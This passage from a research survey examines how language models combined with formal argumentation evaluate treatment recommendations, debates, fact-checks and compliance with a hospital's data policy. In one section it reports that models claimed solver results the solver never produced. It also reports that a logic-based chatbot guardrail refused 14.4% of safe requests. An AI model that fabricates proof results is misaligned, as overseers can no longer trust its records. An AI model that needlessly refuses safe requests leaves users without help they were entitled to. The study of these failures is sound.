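The test had 360 patient descriptions, covering every combination of four ages, three states of a genetic marker, five levels of general health, three tumour locations and two sexes. Rules informed and reviewed by an oncologist labelled each of nine treatments for each patient as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended, which made 3,240 labels. The table shows the share of labels that each method matched. "Scheme" means that the model also received a medical argument scheme with critical questions.

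| Method | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Model asked directly | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| ArgLLMs, adapted (four variants) | 0.843–0.868 | 0.822–0.862 |
| ArgEval, options start at 0.5: | | |
| One level of arguments, without / with scheme | 0.691 / 0.801 | 0.881 / 0.862 |
| Two levels, without / with scheme | 0.849 / 0.701 | 0.789 / 0.882 |
| ArgEval, model scores the options: | | |
| One level, without / with scheme | 0.443 / 0.692 | 0.742 / 0.750 |
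| Two levels, without / with scheme | 0.524 / 0.691 | 0.628 / 0.769 |

The best variant scored 0.882, matching about 14 more of the 3,240 labels than gpt-oss-20b did when asked directly. But it was the best of sixteen variants, only two of which beat the model they were built on. Adding the scheme helped in some versions and hurt in others, so a designer could not easily have predicted which variant would do best. ArgEval took much less computation to run, because the model does not have to reason through every treatment for every patient. Even the ArgEval variant that generated the most text produced less than half as much as the plain model that generated the least.

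The scoring was also lenient. "Recommended" matched any score from 0.5 to 1, "maybe recommended" from 0.25 to 0.75, and "not recommended" from 0 to 0.5. If these ranges include their endpoints, a score of exactly 0.5 matches every label, and an option that starts at 0.5 stays there when no argument applies. A separate measure of how well each method ranked the treatments avoids this problem. On that measure, the best variant scored 0.977, against 0.953 for the same model asked directly.

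None of the measures tested whether similar patients received similar recommendations. The data would have allowed such a test, since each patient had a counterpart who differed only in sex, which normally doesn't affect the choice of treatment.

### One correction, many cases

Because cases share their arguments, correcting one case can improve others. Dejl and colleagues demonstrated this with a variant that matched 80.1% of the labels. For the 85-year-old patient, it ranked surgery and a long course of radiotherapy too high. The model had not taken into account that surgeons cannot safely remove a tumour from the thalamus, so the researchers added this to the description of the fact the model had to extract. They also lowered the base scores of four arguments for the long course of radiotherapy and raised those of two arguments against it.

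After these changes, the variant matched 87.8% of all the labels, about 250 more than before. Some of this gain was to be expected, because the missing fact affected every patient with a tumour in the thalamus, a third of the total. The researchers also demonstrated this only once, on a variant they had chosen for its moderate performance. The corrected variant did about as well as the same model asked directly.

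The correction about the thalamus is more convincing than the one about radiotherapy because it states a medical fact that a reader can check. The radiotherapy correction changed six numbers, which under DF-QuAD lowers the treatment's score from 0.515 to 0.4995, just below the 0.5 threshold. The opposing arguments were that a shorter course usually suits elderly patients better. Limiting the supporting arguments to younger patients would have expressed that reason directly and been less likely to disturb the results for other patients.

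Mistakes spread in the same way. A fault in the general arguments affects every later case, which Dejl and colleagues think is probably why the variants differed so much. A model that builds a new graph each time makes more scattered errors, so some patients avoid them by chance. A shared error is easier to find and correct, but until someone corrects it, it can affect the same group every time, such as everyone with a tumour in one part of the brain.

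Precedent has a similar drawback. If the hospital's first ruling was wrong because those records could not identify anyone, every judge who follows it will refuse harmless requests. Merely showing a language model past rulings does not avoid this. When Yao and colleagues reversed all the decisions in a store of past cases, DeepSeek's rulings on new requests shifted by 25 points towards the reversed decisions.

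The hospital should therefore let a ruling become binding only after a person has reviewed it, and give someone the authority to overrule it later. It should also record which precedents and shared arguments each ruling relied on, so that when one of them turns out to be wrong, a program can list every past case that needs a new ruling.

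## Turning policies and transcripts into formal arguments

Dung's semantics and ASPIC+ give the right result only if the rules, facts and attacks they start from are right. In a hybrid system a language model usually supplies these, so every formal guarantee depends on its translation. The model has to find the rules and exceptions in the policy, work out which rule each exception limits, find the claims in the transcript, and label which claims attack or support which others. In the hospital case, one error in any of these tasks reverses the ruling:

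| Task | Error | Arguments that stand | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding rules | The model overlooks Rule 3, so there is no argument C | B, K | Complies |
| Deciding scope | The model reads Rule 3 as an exception to Rule 1, so C attacks A instead of B | B, C, K | Complies |
| Finding claims | The researcher says the board "will have renewed it by now", and the model records a renewal as a fact, which defeats C | B, K, the renewal | Complies |
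| Labelling relations | The model marks C as supporting B, because both are about the approval | B, C, K | Complies |

The correct ruling is that the disclosure does not comply. All four graphs are well formed, and a program would evaluate each one correctly. Errors can also cause wrongful refusals. A model that overlooked Rule 2 would refuse a researcher whose approval was current.

### Exceptions and the rules they limit

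A model can apply a general rule but silently omit an exception that appears later in the text. *From Statute to Control Flow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces NormBench, a benchmark for measuring this error. It contains 2,290 provisions from Chinese law, American tax law, the EU's data-protection regulation and corporate policies, including 500 official English translations of the Chinese provisions.

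Legally trained annotators turned each provision into a *span-grounded deontic tree*. ("Deontic" means concerned with duties and permissions.) The tree splits a provision into branches, each with a condition and an effect, and ties every part to exact words in the text. An exception has to appear twice, as the condition of its own branch and as an exclusion in the branch it limits. The hospital's policy would have three branches:

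- If the records identify patients and the requester is not a researcher with ethics approval, the assistant must not disclose them.
- If the requester is a researcher with ethics approval, and the approval is not over a year old, the prohibition does not apply.
- If the records identify patients and the researcher's approval is over a year old, the assistant must not disclose them.

A program can detect when a model lists Rule 3 but leaves the exclusion out of the second branch, though it can't detect an exception that the model never listed.

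Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were much better at quoting provisions than at connecting their parts. Between 71% and 79% of the passages they cited were faithful to the source, but they scored only 0.22 to 0.25 out of 1 for attaching the parts correctly. For exceptions to exceptions, the score fell to 0.07 for GPT-5.2 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. The hospital's policy has this structure, since Rule 3 limits Rule 2 and Rule 2 limits Rule 1. Claude Opus 4.5 also produced different trees when it read the same provision in Chinese and in English, with an average match score of only 0.38.

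The attachment scores are strict, because a model that marks slightly different words from the annotators also loses credit for the links between those words. The models score about 0.6 on a more lenient similarity measure, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that most of the trees need only small repairs. But a simple program that attached exceptions by rule of thumb scored 0.63, so the lenient score is weak evidence that the models understood the structure.

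All three models date from late 2025. Newer ones probably do better, although GPT-5.5 still had trouble working out which rules affected which others in SafePyramid.

Sometimes the wording leaves the scope open. If Rule 2 exempted "doctors and researchers with ethics approval", a reader couldn't tell whether doctors need approval too. The annotators marked 198 passages as ambiguous, about one for every twelve provisions, mostly because rules overlapped and the text gave neither priority. A system that must produce exactly one tree will pick one reading of such passages without flagging the ambiguity.

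### Claims, attacks and invented premises

Language models are better at detecting that a passage contains an argument than at identifying what kind of argument it is. Held and Habernal (2025), in *Contemporary LLMs struggle with extracting formal legal arguments*, tested models on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in which experts had marked 15 types of argument, such as appeals to precedent or to a law's purpose. Fine-tuned versions of Flan-T5 and Llama 3.3 scored 0.96 and 0.97 out of 1 at separating arguments from other text. At naming the type, they averaged 0.32 and 0.30, while RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained on legal text, averaged 0.41.

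That average gives every type equal weight, although four of the types appeared only once in the test. When common types count for more, Llama 3.3 ties with RoBERTa at 0.73. Giving Llama 3.3 the experts' guidelines lowered its equal-weight average from 0.30 to 0.22. In a policy debate, a mislabelled type would cause a system that relies on argument schemes to select the wrong critical questions.

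Flan-T5 and Llama 3.3 are old models, and the test did not cover attacks or supports. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) tested the newer GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Their system lists the statements in a text, picks out the main conclusion, and then identifies which statements support or attack it, which support or attack those, and so on. On 42 short arguments from a textbook, it found the conclusion 92.5% of the time and got 80.6% of the links right. If each of the three attacks in the hospital example had an 80.6% chance of being right, and the errors were independent, the whole graph would be right only 52% of the time.

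Even that estimate may be too high, because the 80.6% covers only links between statements the system had already found and leaves out counterarguments. The system did worse on longer texts. On student essays it scored close to zero for links, partly because it had to mark exactly the same words as the annotators. When the researchers supplied the correct passages, its score rose only to 0.23, compared with 0.52 on medical abstracts. So GPT-5 and related models do not extract arguments reliably, at least in this design.

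The system also builds graphs without cycles, so it can't record two arguments that attack each other. In the case of the emergency doctor and the sealed records, it would have to drop one of the two attacks or merge the arguments. Dropping one attack would settle a question that the policy leaves open.

Models also add premises that nobody stated. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) had five models translate clauses from confidentiality agreements into logic so that a solver could determine whether a clause implied a given statement, contradicted it or did neither. One clause required each party to return all materials on request, and the question was whether the recipient could keep some. The translation added permissions and continuing obligations that were not in the clause. A model could similarly add a premise to the hospital's policy that approvals normally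 renew automatically.

People also find this boundary hard to draw. When the researchers relabelled several hundred examples by strict logic, 89 changed from a definite answer to "neither", because the original answer came from a sensible legal reading that relied on something the text left out. Two trained annotators agreed on 81% of the labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether a clause contained enough information for a definite answer.

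Wang and colleagues also asked each model to give the solver's answer itself. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the five, this raised accuracy from 74.5% to 83.0%. But the models reported answers that the solver did not give, at rates from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B (28.6% excluding programs that failed to run). In a compliance system, the record would then describe a formal proof that never took place. Ordinary software can easily prevent this by running the solver and copying its answer into the record.

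### When does a record identify a patient?

Even a perfect translation of Rule 1 would contain the word "identify", or a symbol for it, and logic can't determine whether that term applies to records with birth dates, postcodes and rare diagnoses but no names.

*Legal interpretation and AI* (Janeček and Sartor, 2026) describes two ways the designers of early expert systems handled such terms. The program could ask the official handling the case whether the term applied, or an engineer could decide in advance by adding a rule, for example that a bicycle is a vehicle. The engineer's rule produces consistent results, but it takes the power to interpret away from the official. It can also be too broad. A park officer would probably let a small child ride a bicycle past a "No vehicles" sign, but a program with the bicycle rule would forbid it unless someone had added an exception.

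With formal argumentation, nobody has to choose a reading before the case arises. Janeček and Sartor treat each reading as the conclusion of a defeasible argument, based on a recognised method of interpretation such as ordinary meaning, technical meaning, precedent or purpose. The hospital's system might contain these two:

- **Ordinary meaning:** In everyday speech, a record identifies someone if it names them. Therefore "identify" should exclude records without names.
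- **Purpose:** Rule 1 exists to stop outsiders from learning who the patients are, and someone could work that out from a birth date, a postcode and a rare diagnosis. Therefore "identify" should include records with all three.

Each conclusion leads to a classification of the records that either supplies or contradicts the premise of argument A. If the hospital ranks purpose higher, A has its premise and, because the approval has lapsed, the disclosure does not comply. If the hospital ranks ordinary meaning higher, A loses its premise, K stands and the disclosure complies. If it ranks neither higher, the grounded extension leaves the ruling open, and the burden of proof or a person has to settle it. People can also argue about the ranking, for instance by giving reasons why purpose should prevail in privacy rules.

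This separates two questions that a single yes or no would combine. An expert can test whether outsiders could recognise the patients, but the hospital still has to decide what "identify" means, including whether purpose should outrank everyday usage.

Language models can help by suggesting interpretations of a rule. When Janeček and Sartor asked ChatGPT 5.2 about bicycles in the park, it listed several purposes the rule might have and explained how each affected the answer. They still conclude that lawyers should never treat a model as an authority on interpretation, and they urge extreme caution about agents that act on their own reading of a rule. Part of their case is that models reason poorly and invent sources, but that objection weakens as models improve. A better reason is that the hospital is responsible for its policy, so it should decide what the policy means. An assistant can't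 stop to ask about every record, but it could ask the hospital once about each new type of record and treat the answer as a precedent.

### Catching translation errors

No single remedy deals with all four kinds of error, and the costs differ widely:

| Remedy | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People encode the policy once | Missing rules and wrong scope | Misread facts in each case | Expert time, needed again whenever the policy changes |
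| A controlled language | Missing rules and wrong priorities, if the policy's authors read the translation | Whatever the authors skim over | Learning the permitted sentences and rewording rules that don't fit them |
| Links to the source text | Invented rules and claims | Real passages attached to the wrong rule | Little computing, but a reader's time to follow the links |
| Several independent extractions | Errors that vary between runs | Errors that all the runs share | Extra model calls for every case, and someone to resolve disagreements |
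| Automatic checks | Missing fields, broken links and forbidden cycles | Well-formed graphs that misstate the policy | Writing the checks; running them costs almost nothing |

A controlled language is a small set of ordinary sentence patterns with fixed meanings. *LLM-COGNICA* (Koumi and Kakas, 2026) describes a system in which a language model translates a policy into such sentences and a program turns them into arguments with priorities. The patterns use words such as IF, UNLESS and ONLY IF, with ALWAYS to strengthen a rule and MAYBE to weaken it. Rules 1 and 2 might become "IF the records identify patients THEN refuse disclosure UNLESS the requester is a researcher with ethics approval". A hospital administrator reading the translation could notice that Rule 3 was missing, which would be much harder in logical notation.

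To test the translation, Koumi and Kakas had language models write 550 policies and used OpenAI's o3-mini to translate them. A manual review found that 203 translations (37%) needed correction. The model usually handled exceptions well but often missed a rule's strength when the policy only implied it. Among policies that combined ordinary and strong rules, 91% of the translations needed correction.

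Suppose the hospital means its rule on sealed records to be absolute, but writes only that "sealed records stay sealed". If the translation leaves out ALWAYS, the emergency doctor's rule has the same strength, and the system reports a dilemma instead of refusing. Software that scores how similar the rule and its translation are in meaning is unlikely to catch this. In the study, 35% to 40% of translations needed correction whether their similarity scores were high or low.

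The formal program can also search a translated policy for situations in which two conclusions have equal support. It could find the conflict between the rules on emergency doctors and sealed records before any doctor needed an answer. A language model might not notice the conflict. Given 80 scenarios that the translated policies left open, o3-mini answered "maybe" only about 40% of the time and otherwise gave a definite answer.

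Most of the test policies had only two or three sentences, so a real safety policy would probably need more corrections. On the other hand, o3-mini is an old model. The live system now uses o4-mini, but Koumi and Kakas report no translation results for it, so the study doesn't show how much newer models help.

Links to the source text are useful in any design because a program can instantly check whether a quoted passage exists. They don't solve the problem of scope, as the NormBench scores show. In the second row of the first table, argument C quotes Rule 3 exactly but attacks the wrong argument.

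Pirozelli and colleagues noticed that their graphs varied considerably between runs, and suggested generating several and choosing the most coherent. If a system combines runs instead, its error rates depend on how it does so. Suppose each run independently has a 20% chance of overlooking Rule 3 and a 10% chance of inventing an attack. If the system keeps everything that any of three runs found, the chance of missing Rule 3 falls to 0.8%, but the chance of including an invented attack rises to 27%. If it keeps only what at least two runs found, it misses Rule 3 about 10% of the time and includes an invented attack less than 3% of the time. Runs of the same model will often share mistakes, so the real benefit would be smaller. It is safer to have a person check where the runs disagree.

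Many systems use another language model to check the graph. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) compared this with checks by ordinary software. They took 112 short texts with argument graphs drawn by people, and damaged copies of the graphs in 404 ways, for example by deleting a required field or making arguments support each other in a circle. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a recent model, caught between 93% and 100% of each type of damage in all three attempts. But it also flagged 11 of the 112 undamaged graphs (9.8%) as faulty, and its verdict on 6.2% of them changed when it was given the same graph again. The software caught all the damage it was designed to detect, raised no false alarms and took about a millisecond per graph, compared with almost three seconds for the model.

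Gemini's false alarm rate was 13.8% on graphs with exceptions and 5.6% on the others. In some of these false alarms, it mistook a premise that blocks an argument for one that supports it, which is the labelling error in the hospital table. A reviewer that makes this mistake could introduce errors into a correct graph.

Bąba and Chudziak propose running exact checks first, then formal semantics, and leaving only what remains to model reviewers, debate and finally people. They have not yet built the formal-semantics stage, and it would need a change for compliance rulings because, as proposed, it flags any graph whose main claim loses. The main claim in the hospital's graph is K, which ought to lose. The experiment also did not test whether software can catch a misread policy, because the damage was purely structural. A program that checks for missing fields and circles would accept all four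 of the faulty hospital graphs.

### Is hand-encoding still too expensive?

Hand-encoding kept the early expert systems small. For NormBench, a language model wrote the first drafts and experts corrected them. The experts' work took about 232 hours, or six minutes per provision, including the time for two people to annotate the harder passages. In a sample of 200 drafts, only 40% had the right structure, and the share fell to 25% for exceptions to exceptions. Chen and colleagues also had people annotate 100 provisions without drafts, but they don't report how long that took, so how much time the model saved is unknown.

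At six minutes per rule, a policy with thirty rules would take three hours. It would actually take longer, because NormBench treats each provision separately and leaves vague terms undefined. Thirty rules also give 870 ways for one rule to limit another, although a reader can dismiss most of them at a glance. Even thirty hours would be a small amount of work for rules that a system applies to thousands of requests.

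Nobody can extract the facts of every request by hand, so a sensible division of labour is for people to check the encoding of the policy once and for models to extract the facts each time, much as ArgEval reuses general arguments built from medical guidelines. Language models therefore remove most of the work that writing rules and entering facts used to take. People still have to check the rules and decide what the vague ones mean, which seems manageable for a short policy.

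The people who check an encoding should test it as well as read it. In the numerical version of the hospital case, drawing the exemption as an attack instead of a support reversed a ruling, even though both drawings look reasonable on paper. The hospital could keep a few dozen cases with agreed answers, such as approvals that are ten months old, fourteen months old and undated, and run them after every change to the policy. The fourteen-month case would reveal whether Rule 3 was missing or attached to the wrong rule.

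## Whether formal evaluation makes decisions more accurate

Once the hospital has a checked encoding of its policy, it can let a program compute each ruling, or show the same arguments to a language model and let the model rule. A fair test of these two options keeps the arguments fixed and changes only the method of evaluating them. Comparing a complete hybrid system with a plain prompt doesn't isolate that difference, because the hybrid usually also has extra arguments, extra model calls or a stronger model. Han and colleagues ran a test with fixed arguments as part of a larger comparison on debates and fact-checking.

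### Qnt-Arg and six sets of debates

Their method for debates, Qnt-Arg, takes a transcript and a claim about the outcome, for instance that the petitioner wins:

1. For each selected speaker, a language model writes an argument from that speaker's point of view and labels it as supporting or attacking the claim.
2. In the deeper version, the model then writes one supporting and one attacking argument per speaker, each aimed at an argument from step 1.
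3. The model scores the validity of each argument and, separately, of its link to its target.
4. A second model reads the transcript and estimates how likely the claim is to be true. This estimate becomes the claim's base score.
5. DF-QuAD computes the claim's final strength, and the system predicts "true" if the result is at least 0.5.

DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote and scored the arguments. Perplexity Decider, a "decision model" that scores a fixed list of answers instead of writing text, produced the estimate in step 4. The table pools all six sets of debates.

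| Method | Correct out of 2,186 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ArgLLM, two levels of arguments | 1,413 | 64.6% |
| ArgLLM, one level | 1,436 | 65.7% |
| DeepSeek, asked directly | 1,626 | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek, majority of five answers | 1,671 | 76.4% |
| Decider, asked directly | 1,683 | 77.0% |
| Qnt-Arg, one level | 1,712 | 78.3% |
| Qnt-Arg, two levels | 1,714 | 78.4% |

The ArgLLMs in this test started the claim at a neutral score of 0.5, a setting that also did worse than direct questions in the original experiments. This explains only part of the gap, because Qnt-Arg still reached 72.4%, almost eight points above the two-level ArgLLM, when Han and colleagues gave it the same neutral start and a single combined score for each argument. The main remaining difference is that Qnt-Arg builds its arguments around the people who spoke in the debate, while an ArgLLM writes a standard pair, one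 for and one against. Better arguments therefore seem to have helped more than any change to the scoring, although Qnt-Arg can also have more arguments.

### The same arguments, read or calculated

The next table compares ways of reaching a decision from the two-level arguments, with Decider's own answers for reference.

| What makes the decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A count of how many speakers' arguments favour the claim | 71.8% |
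| DeepSeek, reading the arguments | 73.9% |
| DF-QuAD, with the claim starting at 0.5 | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek, reading the arguments, links, scores and Decider's estimate | 75.1% |
| Decider's estimate alone | 77.0% |
| DF-QuAD, starting from Decider's estimate | 78.4% |

The calculation got 73 more cases right than DeepSeek (3.3 percentage points) when both used the same graph, scores and estimate. This is probably the best evidence so far that a fixed procedure can evaluate arguments more accurately than a model that reads them.

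But DeepSeek scored below the 77.0% it could have reached by copying Decider's estimate. DF-QuAD has to use the estimate, because it starts there and adjusts it only in response to the arguments. Of DF-QuAD's 3.3-point lead over DeepSeek, 1.9 points come from DeepSeek doing worse than the estimate and 1.4 from DF-QuAD improving on it. Without the estimate, DF-QuAD's lead shrinks to 18 cases, and DeepSeek didn't have the argument scores in that comparison.

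Most of Qnt-Arg's lead over asking DeepSeek directly also comes from using Decider. When DeepSeek supplied the initial estimate as well as everything else, the method scored 75.3% and got only 20 more cases right than asking DeepSeek directly. Taking the majority of five DeepSeek answers was more accurate, so a hospital with access to one model would do better with that approach, at least on these debates.

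The calculation helped most when Decider was unsure. Where Decider was at least 80% confident in either answer, Qnt-Arg corrected 25 of its errors and introduced 33 new ones. The reported percentages imply that this group had about 1,270 cases. Among the other 900 or so, Qnt-Arg produced a net gain of 39 correct answers. Keeping Decider's confident answers and building graphs only for the uncertain cases would have given eight more correct answers than using Qnt-Arg on every case, and avoided building more than half of the graphs. The 80% cutoff would need to be tested on new cases, though, because it is easy to pick a good cutoff after seeing the results.

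### Winning a debate and being right

Qnt-Arg's accuracy also depends on what counts as a correct answer. The six datasets record different things:

| Debates | Cases | What the label records | Decider | Majority of five | Qnt-Arg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change My View, an online forum | 498 | Whether a reply changed the original poster's mind | 70.3% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| DebateArt, a debating website | 94 | Whether the side in favour won | 77.7% | 74.5% | 76.6% |
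| CEDAR, debates in Chinese | 489 | Whether the affirmative side won | 66.5% | 60.1% | 67.9% |
| IQ2, public debates | 105 | Whether the side in favour gained more audience support | 60.0% | 56.2% | 60.0% |
| US Supreme Court cases | 500 | Whether the petitioner won | 76.6% | 83.6% | 81.0% |
| Wikipedia deletion discussions | 500 | Whether an article was kept, deleted, merged or redirected | 97.8% | 97.2% | 97.8% |

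In the forum and the public debates, the label records which side persuaded people. The winners on DebateArt and in CEDAR may have argued better, but neither kind of win makes a side right. If the weaker case wins one debate in five, a judge who always identifies the better-supported side will score 80%, and a judge who is good at predicting what impresses an audience could score higher. In the hospital debate, the defender might persuade most listeners by confidently claiming that the ethics board would renew the approval. A dataset labelled by persuasion would record a win for the defender, although argument C still stands and the disclosure does not comply.

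In one of the paper's examples, the calculation predicts persuasion. The motion was that competitive sports should accept performance-enhancing drugs. The side in favour gained 19 points of audience support and the side against lost four, but Decider had given a score of only 0.385 to the claim that the side in favour would win. Two of the generated rebuttals argued that the opponents' emotional anecdotes were weak evidence and would not convert undecided voters. The claim's strength was 0.526 with those rebuttals and 0.492 without them, so they changed the prediction from wrong to right. Whether an anecdote will convert voters is relevant to predicting a vote, but it should not affect a ruling on compliance.

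Tests of legal reasoning have a similar weakness. *On Evaluating Legal-Reasoning Capabilities of Generative AI* (Prakken, 2024) discusses an experiment in which mock jurors read complaints about cryptocurrency fraud. The jurors found the allegations proven in 88% of cases when a lawyer had written the complaint and in 80% when ChatGPT had. The experimenters concluded that ChatGPT wrote convincing complaints, but Prakken points out that they did not directly test its reasoning. He makes the same objection to bar exams, which reward knowledge of the law as well as reasoning.

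The Supreme Court and Wikipedia labels are closer to what the hospital needs, because they record decisions people made under law or written policy. On these thousand cases, a majority vote of five DeepSeek answers got 904 right, Qnt-Arg 894 and Decider 872. The Wikipedia discussions were too easy to show differences between the better methods, probably because participants tend to state the outcome they want. Qnt-Arg led Decider by 31 cases overall, and 22 of those came from the Supreme Court, where majority voting did better than Qnt-Arg.

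Exam questions about statutes have cleaner labels because the answer doesn't depend on popularity with an audience. In one task of COLIEE, an annual competition in legal information processing, a system receives a statement and the relevant articles of a statute and answers whether the articles entail the statement. According to *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026* (2026), the 2025 winner relied mainly on few-shot prompting (showing a Japanese language model some worked examples), and the runner-up generated its examples from an analysis of causes and effects in civil law. Neither description includes a program that computes which arguments stand.

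Explicit legal structure can still help on this task. Prakken reports an older study in which GPT-3 scored 61% to 75% on COLIEE questions with ordinary prompts, and 66% to 81% when the prompt named a method of legal reasoning to follow. GPT-3 did all the reasoning itself in both conditions, so the study supports structured prompting more than formal evaluation. A symbolic program would answer every question correctly if someone first formalised the law and the question correctly, but the test would then mostly measure the quality of the formalisation.

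### Weighing passages that conflict

In fact-checking, the labels don't depend on persuasion, and formal methods serve a different purpose, which is to sort out conflicting sources. ArgRAG treats each retrieved passage as an argument for or against a claim, gives every passage a starting strength of 0.5, and computes the claim's strength with quadratic energy. Han and colleagues also designed a second method, Qlt-Arg, in which passages attack less credible ones that contradict them. Qlt-Arg then shows a language model all the passages, their credibility scores and which ones the grounded extension accepts, and the model gives the final answer.

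In one test question, DeepSeek had to say whether a very hot pepper had burned a hole in the esophagus of a man who ate it. One report's headline described a burn, but its text attributed the hole to a tear caused by vomiting. A decision model called Jev rated the text at 0.62 for credibility and the headline at 0.40, so the text attacked the headline and the grounded extension excluded the headline. DeepSeek answered "yes" from the passages alone but correctly answered "no" with the added notes.

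The table shows accuracy with ten passages per claim.

| Method | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek without passages | 78.6% | 68.0% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek with passages | 78.2% | 78.0% | 83.0% |
| Jev with passages | 76.3% | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| ArgRAG | 68.7% | 62.3% | 79.5% |
| Qlt-Arg on every claim | 80.3% | 77.9% | 82.0% |
| Qlt-Arg only when the extension excludes a passage | 78.4% | 80.5% | 84.0% |

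ArgRAG did worse on all three datasets than ordinary retrieval, which simply gives the passages to DeepSeek. On AVeriTeC, it also did worse than DeepSeek with no passages. A likely reason is that ArgRAG gives every passage the same initial strength, whether it is a careful report or a careless headline. Adding model-estimated scores and link weights raised its AVeriTeC result to 68.8%, still nine points below ordinary retrieval.

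Qlt-Arg's gains are small. The grounded extension usually accepts every passage, so its notes don't help the model choose between them. The researchers added a version that uses Qlt-Arg only when the extension excludes something and otherwise uses DeepSeek with the passages. This version beat ordinary retrieval on all three datasets, but with ten passages the improvements amount to one, five and two claims, since the percentages imply about 600 claims in CONFACT and 200 in each of the others.

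Running Qlt-Arg on every claim gave a larger gain on CONFACT, which Han and colleagues examined more closely. Adding credibility scores alone raised accuracy from 78.2% to 78.5%, adding the grounded extension alone lowered it to 76.7%, and adding both raised it to 80.3%. Information about which passages survived seems to have helped DeepSeek only when combined with their credibility scores. Qlt-Arg got about 25 more claims right than Jev did when reading the passages, but the extension had accepted everything for about 11 of those claims. Something other than the formal layer, most likely the change of model, must account for those 11.

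### When a fixed rule declines to decide

A cautious procedure can make few mistakes and still produce fewer correct verdicts than a less cautious one. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, measured this on 300 AVeriTeC claims. For each claim, every method received the same mix of relevant and irrelevant passages.

In the "Tribunal", two roles propose quotations that support or refute the claim. A program checks that the quotations are real, and an auditor decides what each one establishes without being told which side it is meant to help. The program then applies a fixed rule. The verdict is "supported" if all the accepted quotations support the claim, "refuted" if they all contradict it, and "conflicting" if accepted quotations on both sides remain unresolved. If no quotations are accepted, the Tribunal abstains. This rule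 is much simpler than Dung's semantics, but like them, it computes the verdict from accepted reasons instead of asking a model for one.

| Method, all with Qwen 3.5 9B | Correct out of 300 | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 186 | 3,754 |
| Majority of five judges | 196 | 18,678 |
| Tribunal alone | 164 | 17,244 |
| Judge, replaced by the Tribunal whenever it decides | 195 | about 21,000 |

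When the Tribunal reached a verdict, it was right 78% of the time, slightly more often than the judge (75%). It lost because it abstained on 132 claims, including 63 that the judge had right. The sample also put it at a disadvantage because the correct label for 45 claims was "conflicting", a verdict the Tribunals almost never reached.

Using the judge's answer whenever the Tribunal abstained removed the loss. This combination got nine more claims right than the judge alone, though the 95% interval for the gain reaches zero, and it did no better than five votes using similar compute. With a larger Qwen model as judge, the same kind of combination added between 20 and 30 correct verdicts. That judge withheld a verdict too often and got only 156 claims right on its own, so even the best combination only matched the 186 that the small judge got right alone.

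A compliance system with grounded semantics could use the same fallback, but doing so would sometimes be a mistake. In the case of the emergency doctor and the sealed records, a judge's guess would hide a gap in the policy. The fallback makes more sense when a case is open because the system failed to find the relevant evidence.

### MArgE: several models, one tree

The formal layer might be more useful for combining arguments from different models. In MArgE, three small open models each write up to three arguments about a claim. MArgE merges the arguments into one tree, GPT-4o mini scores them, and then DF-QuAD computes the result. Ng and colleagues tested it on 500 claims of each of the three kinds used for ArgLLMs.

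| Method | Common misconceptions | Multi-step reasoning | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the three small models | 72.4% | 64.2% | 57.0% |
| MArgE, claim starts at 0.5 | 71.5% | 69.5% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 80.2% | 79.4% | 76.0% |
| MArgE, GPT-4o mini scores the claim | 83.7% | 80.4% | 73.3% |

Letting GPT-4o mini score the claim as well as the arguments raised accuracy by 13.3 points on average. As with Qnt-Arg, a good initial estimate matters more than the arguments that adjust it. The best versions of MArgE were more accurate than GPT-4o mini alone on claims about misconceptions but less accurate on medical claims, and overall they judged about nine more claims correctly out of 1,500. Ng and colleagues suggest that the small models knew too little medicine to write useful arguments about it.

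MArgE compares more favorably with debate. Ng and colleagues also had pairs of the small models debate each claim in front of GPT-4o mini, with one debater assigned the correct answer and the other the wrong one. On common misconceptions, the judge reached the right answer in 59.4% to 84.2% of debates between Llama and Phi, depending on which model argued for the correct answer and which spoke first. MArgE scored 81.8% with the same two models. The average across the debate arrangements, about 74%, is a fairer comparison than the best result, because an ordinary user who doesn't know the right answer can't assign the better debater to it.

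### No direct test on AI safety policy

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an argumentation semantics makes rulings under an AI safety policy more accurate. CourtGuard applies safety policies without such a semantics, while ArgEval computes argument strengths from written guidelines on brain tumours. The closest experiments use other kinds of formal layer.

*PL-Guard* (2026) describes a guardrail for chatbots in which a language model estimates the probability of each relevant fact about a request and its response. ProbLog, a probabilistic logic language, then works out what hand-written policy rules imply. On XSTest, 0.5% of unsafe requests got a harmful answer with PL-Guard, compared with 6.0% with a language model as judge and 22.0% with no guardrail. But PL-Guard also refused 14.4% of safe requests, compared with 5.2% for the judge. XSTest has 200 unsafe and 250 safe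 prompts, so PL-Guard made 37 mistakes and the judge made 25. PL-Guard is still the better choice if a harmful answer is more than about twice as bad as a needless refusal. However, a judge instructed to refuse when in doubt might also have given fewer harmful answers and refused more safe requests, so the result doesn't establish that the logic was responsible for the difference.

Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, turn a policy into a Python program that prompts small models with narrow questions and combines the answers. On four tasks drawn from public benchmarks or modelled on deployed AI agents, this method had the highest average accuracy of those they compared. They chose code over logic because real policies often require counting, repeating a check on different parts of a conversation, or asking a question only if an earlier answer makes it relevant. Dung's semantics does none of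 these things, so a hybrid system would need ordinary code to do them before building its graph. For rules that reduce to exact checks, using code also seems to reduce an agent's usefulness very little. In experiments from *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, agents did at least as well on their tasks with coded guardrails as without them.

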